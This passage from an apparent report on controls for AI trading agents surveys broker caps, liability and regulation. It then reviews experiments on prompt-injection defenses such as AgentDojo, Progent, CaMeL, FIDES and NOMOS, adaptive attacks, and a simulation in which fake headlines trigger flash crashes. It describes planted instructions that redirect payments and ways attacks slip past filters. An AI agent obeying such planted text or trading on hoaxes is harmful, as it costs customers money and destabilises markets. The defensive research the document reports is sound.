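Other checks were in the wrong place. Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but the router created the faulty ones. The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The same mistake is possible with an agent if, for example, a customer's software approves a $500 purchase and passes it to another program, which sends it again each time the broker is slow to reply. A cap in the first program would count one order even if the broker received ten. The cap has to apply after the last program that can create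 an order.

Knight also missed warnings before the market opened. One of its systems sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When Knight had reviewed its controls for compliance with the new rule, it mainly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

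### Coinbase, Robinhood and MetaMask

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, began letting customers connect their own agents in June 2026. At launch, it offered a separate portfolio for the agent and promised a maximum trade size for later. Customers can now set an order cap and a rolling 24-hour cap, both in dollars. Coinbase checks every new or edited order against both caps on its own servers and refuses any that would exceed either. The agent can look up its limits but can't change them.

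Coinbase's default is permissive, with no caps unless the customer sets them. If a cap applies and Coinbase cannot work out an order's value, the control fails closed and Coinbase refuses the order. Setting a cap to zero pauses all of the agent's orders.

Coinbase estimates an order's value when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so a market order, which trades at the best available price, can cost more than the estimate. The customer can avoid this for purchases by having the agent specify the amount to spend. The caps do not apply to orders that close a position, to profit-taking and stop-loss orders attached to another order, or to conversions and transfers between the customer's own portfolios. Exempting orders that reduce risk makes sense because blocking them could trap a customer in a falling investment, but a misled agent could then sell a large position at a bad moment in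 a single order.

The agent cannot withdraw money from Coinbase. It may be able to pay approved companies for market data, up to about $5 at a time, from the customer's main balance. The trading caps do not cover these payments. Coinbase warns that its servers do not enforce a research budget given to the agent as an instruction.

The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that Coinbase had added a loss halt, which stops the agent from placing trades if the portfolio loses more than a percentage chosen by the customer. The agent can't trade again until the customer turns trading back on in the app. Changing the settings requires the customer's password and a second proof of identity. Coinbase has not yet released a planned control over which kinds of product the agent may trade.

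Robinhood mainly limits the agent by the money in its dedicated account. That limit doesn't prevent the agent from spending the whole deposit in one order. Robinhood's product page advertises approval of each trade, which is on by default but optional. Approval also varies by agent. In Coinbase's own tests, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order in one turn.

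A dedicated account protects the customer's other money but not their privacy, because Robinhood also lets the agent read the customer's other accounts. Once information from those accounts reaches the company that runs the agent, that company's own terms apply to it.

The deposit also reliably limits losses for only some investments. An investor who buys shares with cash can lose no more than they paid. Miczulski reports in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* that Robinhood added options soon after the launch, and Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment.

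MetaMask makes software for holding and using cryptocurrency. According to MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, the company's wallet for agents has a rolling 24-hour cap on the value that leaves it. The wallet prompts the customer to choose the cap at the first transaction. Before signing a transaction, MetaMask simulates it to estimate its value. If the transaction is above the cap, the customer has to approve it with a second factor, such as a code from another device.

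This is more flexible than a refusal, but it protects the customer only if they read the request. It resembles the European procedure for overriding a blocked order, except that one person decides alone. The cap matters more here than at Coinbase, because the outflow includes transfers to other people.

MetaMask's count omits signed permissions such as those used by Permit2, a system in which a signature lets another program move the holder's tokens. If MetaMask can't simulate a transaction, the customer has to rely on an allowlist instead of the count.

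| Product | Main limit on amount | Above the limit | Outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Order cap and rolling cap, if the customer sets them | The order is refused | Closing orders, attached exits, conversions, transfers between portfolios and data payments |
| Robinhood | Money in the dedicated account | The agent has no more money to spend | How fast the agent spends the deposit, and what it reads in other accounts |
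| MetaMask | Rolling cap on value leaving the wallet | The customer must approve with a second factor | Signed permissions and transactions that MetaMask can't simulate |

### A $10,000 account under three limits

Suppose a customer gives an agent a Coinbase portfolio with $10,000 in cash. The customer sets a $500 cap per order, a $2,000 rolling 24-hour cap, and a halt on trading if the portfolio loses 5% of its starting value. The agent trades one volatile coin. The table applies Coinbase's published rules and ignores fees.

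| Time | Request | Result | Counted in the last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | Buy $600 | Refused, above the order cap | $0 |
| Monday 9:01 | Buy $500 | Accepted | $500 |
| Monday 9:02 | Buy $500 | Accepted | $1,000 |
| Monday 9:03 | Market order with an estimated value of $490, which costs $505 | Accepted | $1,490 |
| Monday 10:00 | Buy $500 | Accepted | $1,990 |
| Monday 10:05 | Buy $100 | Refused, only $10 left | $1,990 |
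| Monday 11:00 | Convert $3,000 from dollars to USDC, a digital dollar | Accepted, exempt | $1,990 |
| Monday 15:00 | Close the whole position, worth about $2,000 | Accepted, exempt | $1,990 |
| Monday 15:01 | Buy $500 | Refused, only $10 left | $1,990 |
| Tuesday 9:01 | Buy $500 | Accepted, because Monday's first purchase has left the window | $1,990 |

Two of the accepted requests are larger than $500, and neither adds to the rolling total. The market order cost $505 but counts as $490. Closing the position does not free room under the rolling cap, so the agent cannot buy and sell the same $2,000 repeatedly in one day. Under MetaMask's method, both directions of a swap count, so buying $500 of a coin and swapping it back would use $1,000 of the limit.

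These limits work well against slow losses. Suppose the agent buys $2,000 of the coin each day, sells it that evening, and loses 2%, or $40, to fees and poor prices. After 13 days the portfolio is down $520, or 5.2%, and the halt stops the agent.

These limits work less well when the agent keeps what it buys, even if every order is within the caps. If the agent spends $2,000 of a $10,000 portfolio on a coin on Monday and the coin falls 60% overnight, the portfolio loses $1,200, or 12%. The halt is triggered during the fall but does not sell the coin. If the agent instead buys $2,000 a day and holds, it has invested the full $10,000 by Friday. A 20% fall over the weekend then leaves $8,000, and the loss can keep growing after the halt.

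The halt could delay a sale, because the agent can't place new trades until the customer turns trading back on. If the 5% is then measured from the new value, the allowed losses compound. Three halts, each at exactly 5%, would leave 0.95³ × $10,000, or about $8,574.

A stop-loss attached to each purchase would sell without waiting for the agent or the customer, and Coinbase's caps would not block it, but it cannot guarantee a price. If the coin falls from $100 to $85 with no trades in between, a stop-loss set at $95 sells at about $85. A fully invested $10,000 portfolio would lose 15%, or $1,500.

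An order cap limits the size of each purchase and a rolling cap limits the pace, but neither limits how much the agent can accumulate over several days. A limit on total holdings would address this more directly. RTS 6 requires firms that trade derivatives to have controls on their maximum positions. A customer who wants to risk at most $2,000 can put only $2,000 in the agent's portfolio and give the agent no access to any other. This works for ordinary cryptocurrency purchases, but Coinbase lets agents trade US futures only in the customer's default portfolio.

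### Who bears the losses

Coinbase's terms make users "solely responsible" for reviewing and authorizing trades made through agents. Robinhood (2026) tells customers in its terms that they assume all risk for their agents' orders, and that the company does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents. Yet in its launch announcement, Robinhood promised that support staff could review what the customer asked the agent to do, compare it with what the agent did, and help resolve disputes.

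There is a reasonable case for making the customer responsible for an agent's bad trades. The customer chooses the agent, writes its instructions and decides whether to approve each trade. The broker usually receives only the order, without the reasons for it. If brokers had to pay for every bad trade, customers could take large risks at the brokers' expense.

There is also a case for making the broker bear some of the losses. The broker designs the connection and is well placed to enforce a cap that the agent cannot change, while most customers can't judge how often a model misreads an instruction or follows a malicious one. A broker that bears none of the losses also has less reason to make strict limits the default. The case is stronger for losses caused by missing or faulty controls than for ordinary losses. If a broker accepts a $5,000 order despite a $500 cap, the failure is in software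 that only the broker controls.

The terms also do not settle what the law requires. In a LexBlog article, lawyers at Husch Blackwell ask whether an agent that chooses trades for a customer legally gives "investment advice". If so, the adviser could be the developer, the platform or the company that licenses the software. The lawyers expect responsibility for harm to be just as contested, and compare it with the years of litigation over whether developers of cryptocurrency software were liable for how people used it.

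Rules that depend on intent are also difficult to apply to agents. US law on futures and other commodity markets prohibits spoofing, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it is carried out. The Husch Blackwell lawyers find it unclear who, if anyone, has the required intent when an agent, without being asked to, places and cancels orders in a pattern that misleads other traders. Regulators have held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but those cases did not involve a system that forms its own plan.

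### Whether existing rules reach customers' own agents

The market access rule covers every order for an exchange-traded security that a broker with market access submits, so an agent's stock order has to pass the same automated checks as any other. But the thresholds in those checks are meant to limit the broker's financial exposure and protect the market. If an agent spends a customer's entire $10,000 in cash on a worthless stock, the broker loses nothing, and the order may be too small to look like a mistake. A broker can therefore comply fully with the rule and still let the customer lose everything. The rule also doesn't cover futures contracts or cryptocurrencies that are not securities.

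RTS 6 similarly places its duties on investment firms, so it does not require private customers to build kill functions or price limits into their own agents.

In 2026 American regulators mostly repeated that existing rules apply to AI. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules. He said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. The speech gave his own views, not those of the SEC as an institution.

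The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the SEC, took the same position. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January post about how its member firms use agents, FINRA created no new requirements and reminded firms that its rules are technology-neutral. Its annual oversight report recommends testing AI models thoroughly and monitoring their prompts and outputs, according to the summary in *AI In The Crosshairs* (Young, 2026). At a conference in October, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He also expected that having someone at each firm accountable for the results would become more important as agents act more independently.

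These statements clearly cover a broker that uses its own agent to trade for customers. It is less clear whether they cover an agent that a customer brings from another company, because the broker can argue that it neither uses nor deploys that agent. Robinhood's disclaimer that it does not supervise the agents is consistent with this argument.

Foster and Sherman (2026), joined by five other House Democrats, sent SEC Chairman Atkins 13 questions on June 23. They asked whether a customer's choice to use an outside agent changes any of the broker's duties, such as supervision and recordkeeping. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order size, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether Congress needed to pass new laws. The lawmakers raised the risk that many agents with similar training would make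 the same trades at once, which a cap on each customer's account would not prevent.

The letter requested answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, found no public reply by August 13. *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026) reported that in October the head of the SEC's investment management division told investment advisers not to wait for AI guidance, which might be "too limited and too late".

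## Experiments on permission checks

Regulations and product documents describe what a limit should do, while experiments can measure how many attacks it stops and how much useful work it blocks. In an early example, *Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 95 harmful system tasks on an agent built on gpt-3.5-turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI model. The model complied with 90 of them, and 76 of the resulting attacks succeeded on an unprotected machine. None succeeded when the agent ran in a container. Later experiments test finer controls than a container and also count the legitimate tasks that fail because of them.

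### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of these experiments use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It doesn't include a stockbroker, and researchers have tested trading agents separately. The agent receives a user task, such as paying the bill in a certain file. Some of the material it reads while doing the task contains a planted instruction, such as to send money to an attacker's account. Each test case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, so the banking suite's 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals give 144 cases. The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 629 cases in all, and later versions have 949 cases.

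Researchers usually report three figures:

- the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it;
- the share it completes under attack, without harmful side effects;
- the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

Ordinary code computes these figures, mostly by inspecting the simulated accounts, inboxes and calendars afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because the planted text might mislead it too.

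The models tested in 2024 completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions.

AgentDojo includes a simple permission check called the tool filter. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and picks the tools it needs, and the software removes the others. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 76 of the tasks. With the tool filter, 6.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks, about the same as the 67.1% with no defense. With a classifier that looks for planted instructions, 7.9% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed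 only 42.1% of tasks. When untrusted text was marked with special symbols, 40.2% of attacks succeeded.

More elaborate systems therefore have to improve on a simple list of permitted tools. The list's main weakness is that it cannot restrict how the agent uses a permitted tool. For example, an agent that pays bills needs the payment tool, which is also the tool an attacker wants to use.

### Progent writes rules for each task

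*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts both the tools an agent can call and the arguments of each call. If a user asks an agent to buy $100 of ROAR, a Progent rule could permit the order tool only if the stock is ROAR and the amount is at most $100. Ordinary software compares every call with the rules and refuses any call that no rule permits.

A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, then compares the new rules with the old ones. Progent applies the new rules automatically unless they permit something the old ones didn't, in which case the change needs approval. A planted article might lead the model to propose adding another stock, but the solver would flag the addition. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*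 (2026) warns that hostile text can loosen Progent's rules in this way. The solver prevents this only if the approver rejects bad changes.

With GPT-4o as both agent and rule writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that the share of tasks completed also fell, from 79.4% to 76.3%. In this test, the software automatically approved every expansion of the rules to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote the rules and is little evidence of the value of approval. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the rule changes were expansions, so reviewing those alone would not take much time.

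Yu and colleagues also ran Progent on the banking tasks, using Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule writer. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. They had an interest in the result because they built a competing system, but they explain what caused the failures. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks involved two requests, one to pay the bill in a file and one to pay a bill "like last month". Neither request named the recipient's account, so rules based on the request could not restrict where the money went.

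### CaMeL and FIDES track where data came from

CaMeL and FIDES allow or block an action based partly on where the data behind it came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL works. One model receives the user's request, but no untrusted material, and writes a plan. Another model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against human-written security policies. Suppose a customer asks the agent to send an accountant a summary of a company report. A hostile sentence in the report could distort the summary, but it could not add a step to the plan or change the recipient.

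CaMeL stopped all attacks with some models. According to Yu and colleagues, it completed 77% of tasks in its main test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and the loss ranged from 3 to 32 points across six model configurations. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest, which is fair for the 7-point loss in the main test but not for a loss of 32 points.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted. FIDES hides untrusted data from the planning model behind variable names, such as "body of email 1". The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents. If it opens the variable, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and FIDES refuses sensitive actions such as bank transfers. The planning model can also have a separate model read the hidden text and store its answer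 in another variable.

The researchers wrote three general policies for FIDES by hand. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. With the policies switched off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so hiding the data accounted for most of the improvement.

FIDES with its policies completed far fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. It completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the ordinary agent, and 47.6% of the Slack tasks, compared with 93.3%. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent. A better model made up some of the loss. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

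The test also made labeling easier than it would be in practice. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, whereas a bank would have to decide which data to distrust without knowing where attacks will come from. They also found that AgentDojo sometimes scored an attack as successful even though the policy had blocked it, so a difference of a few attacks between two systems is little evidence that one is more secure.

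### NOMOS takes rules from a written policy

Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, gets its rules from an organization's standing policy rather than from each request. A bank's policy might let the agent pay only recipients whom the user named or who appear in the account's history. A language model translates the policy into rules once, before the agent starts work, and ordinary software checks the rules for certain errors. NOMOS then applies the rules without using a language model.

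On the banking tasks, NOMOS blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but the share of tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. Progent completed 62.5% in the same test. The test had only 16 tasks, so the difference between the two systems is not statistically significant.

NOMOS also stopped the attacks on the task of paying the bill in a file, but only by refusing the real payment too. The genuine account number appears only in the file, as the attacker's number would, so the rule cannot distinguish the account the user meant to pay from the attacker's. This is another case of the confused deputy problem.

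The table gives the AgentDojo results for the four systems, including both tests of Progent. The tests used different models, tasks and versions of the attack, so the figures are more useful for judging each system's effect than for ranking the systems.

| System and test | Who wrote the rules | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with the system |
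|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o, all suites | A model, for each request | 39.9% and 1.0% | 79.4% and 76.3% |
| Progent, Gemma 4 26B, banking | A model, for each request | 46.5% and 5.6% | 79.2% and 62.5% |
| NOMOS, Gemma 4 26B, banking | A model, from a written policy | 46.5% and 0% | 79.2% and 70.8% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o, banking | The researchers | 48 attacks and none | 98.8% and 52.5% |
| CaMeL, main test | The researchers | Nearly all attacks stopped | 84% and 77% |

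### How often generated rules are wrong

A model can write the rules for each task so that people don't have to, but software then enforces the model's mistakes exactly as written. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which tests a rule-based check on tool calls, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

Yu and colleagues counted such mistakes when a model translated the customer-service policies of an airline and a retailer into rules. Their software repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules because they could not work as written. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before taking any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools that authenticate customers. Another rule would have required the customer's approval just to check a flight's status.

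Rules that permit too much are harder to notice than rules that block too much, and *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found many of them. When a model wrote access rules in a single step, 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid something were wrong. It also left out the condition in 60% of policies that depended on who owned a record and 44% of those that depended on the record's status. In a typical error, a policy that refers to "the assigned nurse" becomes a rule that admits any nurse. The paper uses single-step generation as a baseline for its more careful method, so these figures probably overstate the errors of a well-designed system.

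Checking the form of a rule does not catch this kind of error. In *Reparo* (2026), software accepted 99–100% of model-written policies as valid after repairs, but "valid" only means that a policy follows the rules of the policy language, so a policy that admits every nurse is also valid.

Another approach is to infer rules from records of past access. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) had a model do this for a simulated financial-services firm with nine true rules. Over five runs, the model recovered between 56% and 100% of them, and its rules granted at most 0.8% of the requests they should have refused. In *AgentGuardian* (2026), rules learned from an agent's normal activity caught 18 of 20 violations. However, a rule based on 10 examples accepted almost any text, while one based on 60 was much stricter. This could be a problem for a new trading agent, which would have few examples to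 learn from.

People also make mistakes when they write rules, and these experiments rarely measure how often. On the airline tasks, Yu and colleagues found that NOMOS's checked rules did not perform significantly worse than 16 hand-written ones. The test was too small to show the two sets were equally good, but it suggests that checking a rule matters at least as much as who wrote it.

### Leaving the rules to the model

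The alternative is to tell the model the rules and rely on it to follow them. A benchmark called OrgAccess tests this with invented organizations, each with its own hierarchy and permissions. According to *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), even GPT-4.1, a strong OpenAI model at the time, struggled when several rules applied at once.

Training a model on roles helps, but unevenly. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reports that one setup based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, made the right decision 97% of the time on synthetic data, but only 43% of the time when roles were malformed. Software that uses a role table can avoid this problem by refusing any role that is not in the table.

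Yu and colleagues tested a newer model on the airline and retail policies, with no attacker. Gemma 4 26B had the airline's policy in its prompt, yet 234 of its 353 calls that changed something, or 66%, broke the policy. With NOMOS, 3 of 116 did. Compliant calls only fell from 119 to 113, so almost all of the drop in calls came from violations. The 66% figure depends on a strict reading of when the agent must ask for confirmation, and a looser reading gives 37%. Gemma 4 26B is also much weaker than the leading models of 2026, which may follow such policies better.

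Newer models do better against AgentDojo's standard attack. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two models from 2026 resisted it in all 20 banking cases without any defense. The paper's defense, which included an allowlist of known payees, reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. The allowlist had no measurable benefit on this test, but the test was so small that a single blocked payment could lower the score by 20 points. The allowlist also blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, so the models had not ignored the planted text entirely.

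Having a language model decide which tool calls to block is a compromise between fixed rules and trust in the agent. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) had a small model score the risk of each call and blocked those with high scores. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 30 out of 949, which is not a statistically clear improvement. On the banking tasks, they fell only from 12 to 10 out of 144. A larger model would probably judge better, but it would make every call slower and more expensive.

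### Attacks that adapt

Most of these tests use attack text written in advance, so a good score may only mean that a system, or the model behind it, copes with that text. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, suspect that developers have trained many newer models on AgentDojo's standard attack. If so, a score of zero is weak evidence of how these models would respond to an unfamiliar attack.

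In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used software to revise the planted text based on whether earlier attempts had succeeded. They tested ten defenses with five main models. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Systems that restrict the agent's actions held up better. The adaptive attack succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent, one such system, compared with 52.4% when the agent had no defense. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall but reduced completed tasks the most with four of the five models.

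Without a defense, the fixed attack succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. In tests of GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside material, such as a to-do list on a web page, compared with 43–64% for more specific requests. With Progent, the rate was at most 11% for every type of request, partly because Progent often permitted only reading tools when the request was vague. This stops an attacker from moving money, but it can also stop the agent from completing any task on the user's list that requires more than reading.

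*Bounded Agents* (2026) assumes that the attacker already controls the model. The researchers inserted the harmful tool call themselves, so the result depended mainly on the enforcement and not on how well the model resisted. Attacks succeeded in 18 of 609 cases, or about 3%. Four succeeded because the rules did not cover a dangerous combination of actions. For anyone who treats the model as untrusted, this test is more useful than one in which the model may ignore the attack. Such tests are still uncommon. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with public materials and found that few tested defenses against adaptive attacks and most involved a single agent.

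### Longer and less predictable tasks

Tasks in AgentDojo take about 3.5 steps on average, and only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds during the task. This favors systems that fix the plan or the permissions at the start. Li and colleagues designed 60 tasks that take about seven steps and always require a change of plan. For instance, an online shop might require the agent to log in before paying.

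| System, with GPT-4o | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

DRIFT plans the agent's steps in advance but uses a model to judge whether a departure from the plan is acceptable. It completed the most tasks of the four systems. Li is also the lead author of DRIFT, but the test does not seem biased in its favor, since DRIFT still failed over 40% of the tasks that an undefended agent could complete.

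CaMeL's score of zero was almost inevitable, because it fixes the plan at the start and every task requires a new one. The tool filter failed for a similar reason: it removed tools that were needed later. Progent can update its rules, but it made more mistakes with a larger set of tools, and by the later steps it had blocked nearly everything useful. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation. A real product could ask whenever its rules were too strict, but this would interrupt the user more often.

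In the same tests, Meta SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist planted instructions, completed 55% of tasks, and 9% of attacks against it succeeded. Li and colleagues conclude that such training may be more practical than the other defenses. That seems right for an assistant that mostly reads and drafts text, but a 9% success rate is too high for an agent that can empty an account.

How much this matters for trading depends on the instruction. An agent told to buy $100 of ROAR after every 2% fall hardly needs to change its plan, so strict rules would barely hinder it. Researching companies and then choosing what to buy is much more like the tasks in *AgentDyn*.

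### Harmful actions within the rules

The attack success rate counts only attacks that achieve the attacker's specific goal. In 8 of 288 cases in the banking test of NOMOS, the agent made the payment that the planted text had asked for, but sent it to a different payee already in the account's history. The policy allowed these payments, and the customer lost money to someone they had not meant to pay. AgentDojo did not count these cases as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing.

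Lucky guesses can also inflate task completion scores. One banking task in AgentDojo asks the agent to change the account password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions from the planning model, which guessed from a large amount that a transaction was suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo scored this as a success. The guess was right and broke no rule, but the same kind of guess about a real customer's account could lock the customer out for no reason.

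*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent permitted to issue refunds up to a certain amount. A refund below that amount passes the permission check even if a manager should have reviewed it first. The paper proposes a further check based on rules the owner writes, including when to ask for review. This check would catch the refund only if the owner had anticipated the situation.

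Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that change only what the agent writes. If a planted article leads an agent to tell a customer that a failing company is a bargain, the agent has made no forbidden tool call. If the customer then asks for $100 of the stock, the order matches the request, and Progent's rules would permit it.

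## Code audits and market simulations of trading agents

The experiments on permission checks tested one agent and one account at a time. But a trading agent shares its market with other agents, many of which run on the same few models and read the same news. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied the code people use to build these agents and what happens when hundreds of them trade one stock. Their framework, FARSIGHT, rates how well trading agents withstand market shocks and attacks.

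### What the released code leaves out

Wang and Saxena selected 15 academic designs that turn market data into trading decisions, and rated each paper against a checklist. One item was whether the design can stop trading without waiting for a language model, and none of the 15 papers describes a way to do this. This matters because these designs are slow. TradingAgents, the most widely used, has several model-driven analysts and traders debate each decision, and it took more than 240 seconds per decision even in its fastest configuration.

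Seven of the 15 designs have an official code release. For the audit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked each release against the same checklist in three separate runs and cited the file and line for every finding. A script also searched the code for patterns such as calls to a broker. The audit did not involve running the code, so it could miss behavior that appears in use. Claude also saw the ratings of the papers beforehand, which may have influenced its own ratings.

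None of the seven releases has code outside the model that enforces a stop-loss, a position limit or a loss limit. Two contain something that looks like a stop-loss. TradingAgents has a stop-loss field that the model fills in when it writes its report, but no code acts on it. FinAgent has a stop-loss in a strategy that the program never calls. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the release has neither.

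ContestTrade and FinRobot also run model-written code directly on the user's computer, with no sandbox. The same model reads news or social media, so a hostile post could lead to code running with the user's permissions.

No release contains an order path, meaning code that sends orders to a broker. The programs produce recommendations or test strategies on past prices, so their lack of order limits is not a fair criticism of them as research prototypes. But if a developer connects one of these programs to a brokerage account, the agent's orders face only the limits that the developer adds or the broker applies.

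### Three models and a fake headline

To find out how much harm the missing limits could cause, Wang and Saxena first measured how three models trade: OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash. None is among the strongest models of late 2026. They gave each model 108 market snapshots, three times each. Each snapshot described a holding of 300 shares in a large company, the recent prices, and the profit or loss so far. Half also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model responded each time with one order to buy, sell or hold.

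After the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases. Nearly every sale covered the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded; DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases where the price had just dropped 6% and the position was already losing money; and Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

The models also received four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three always sold when they received a fake press release that had cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes in 2000. When they received a false tweet sent from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, while Luna nearly always held and usually replied that the report needed confirmation.

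Gemini's answers to the tweet depended on whether the tweet named President Obama. When it did, as in the original, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. Gemini apparently recognized the event from its training data and did not assess the claim itself. A hoax that an attacker has just written would not be in any model's training data.

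### A simulated market for one stock

Wang and Saxena then put agents that trade like these models into a simulated market. It has one stock, worth $100 throughout, and runs for one hour in steps of one second. Each second the price changes as follows:

change in price = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

Here λ is the price impact, or how much trading one share moves the price. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold as prices become more volatile, because buyers tend to withdraw from volatile markets. Selling 300 shares therefore lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one. "Value traders" pull the price back towards $100. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

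The price stops falling when value traders buy as fast as others sell. Selling 120,000 shares steadily over ten minutes means selling 200 a second. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is too low, so they match that rate once the price is 200/80 = $2.50 too low. In the simulation, the price fell 2.6%.

Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, the time TradingAgents needs. The agents take turns within that interval rather than all deciding at once. One of three shocks begins ten minutes into the hour.

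- **Fake headline.** The report of an SEC investigation reaches about 93% of the agents. Without agents in the market, it lowers the price by only 0.1%.
- **Sell program.** Somebody sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes.
- **Outside crash.** Somebody sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, which alone lowers the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the flash crash of 2010.

Wang and Saxena tested two main controls, neither of which uses a language model. The fast halt freezes new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within 60 seconds by more than three standard deviations of the price changes in a calm minute. The hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and apply a loss halt to any agent that has lost 3% of a full position.

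The table shows the average deepest fall below $100 with 400 agents that trade like DeepSeek.

| Setting | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. The headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. Agents based on the other two models gave similar results. Luna's agents had no effect on the sell program or the outside crash, though, because Luna does not trade in response to price changes alone.

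The 400 agents together hold 120,000 shares, the same number that the sell program sells. Yet the headline leads to a price fall almost four times as deep as the program does, because the agents sell within four minutes and in blocks of 300 shares. Selling all 120,000 shares at an even pace over four minutes would lower the price by about $6. The blocks and the rising price impact probably account for the rest.

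Nobody has compromised an agent in these runs. Every order comes from the right account, with a valid key, for shares the customer owns, so a sandbox and a role check would allow it. An attacker who had bet against the stock before posting the headline would profit from the sales.

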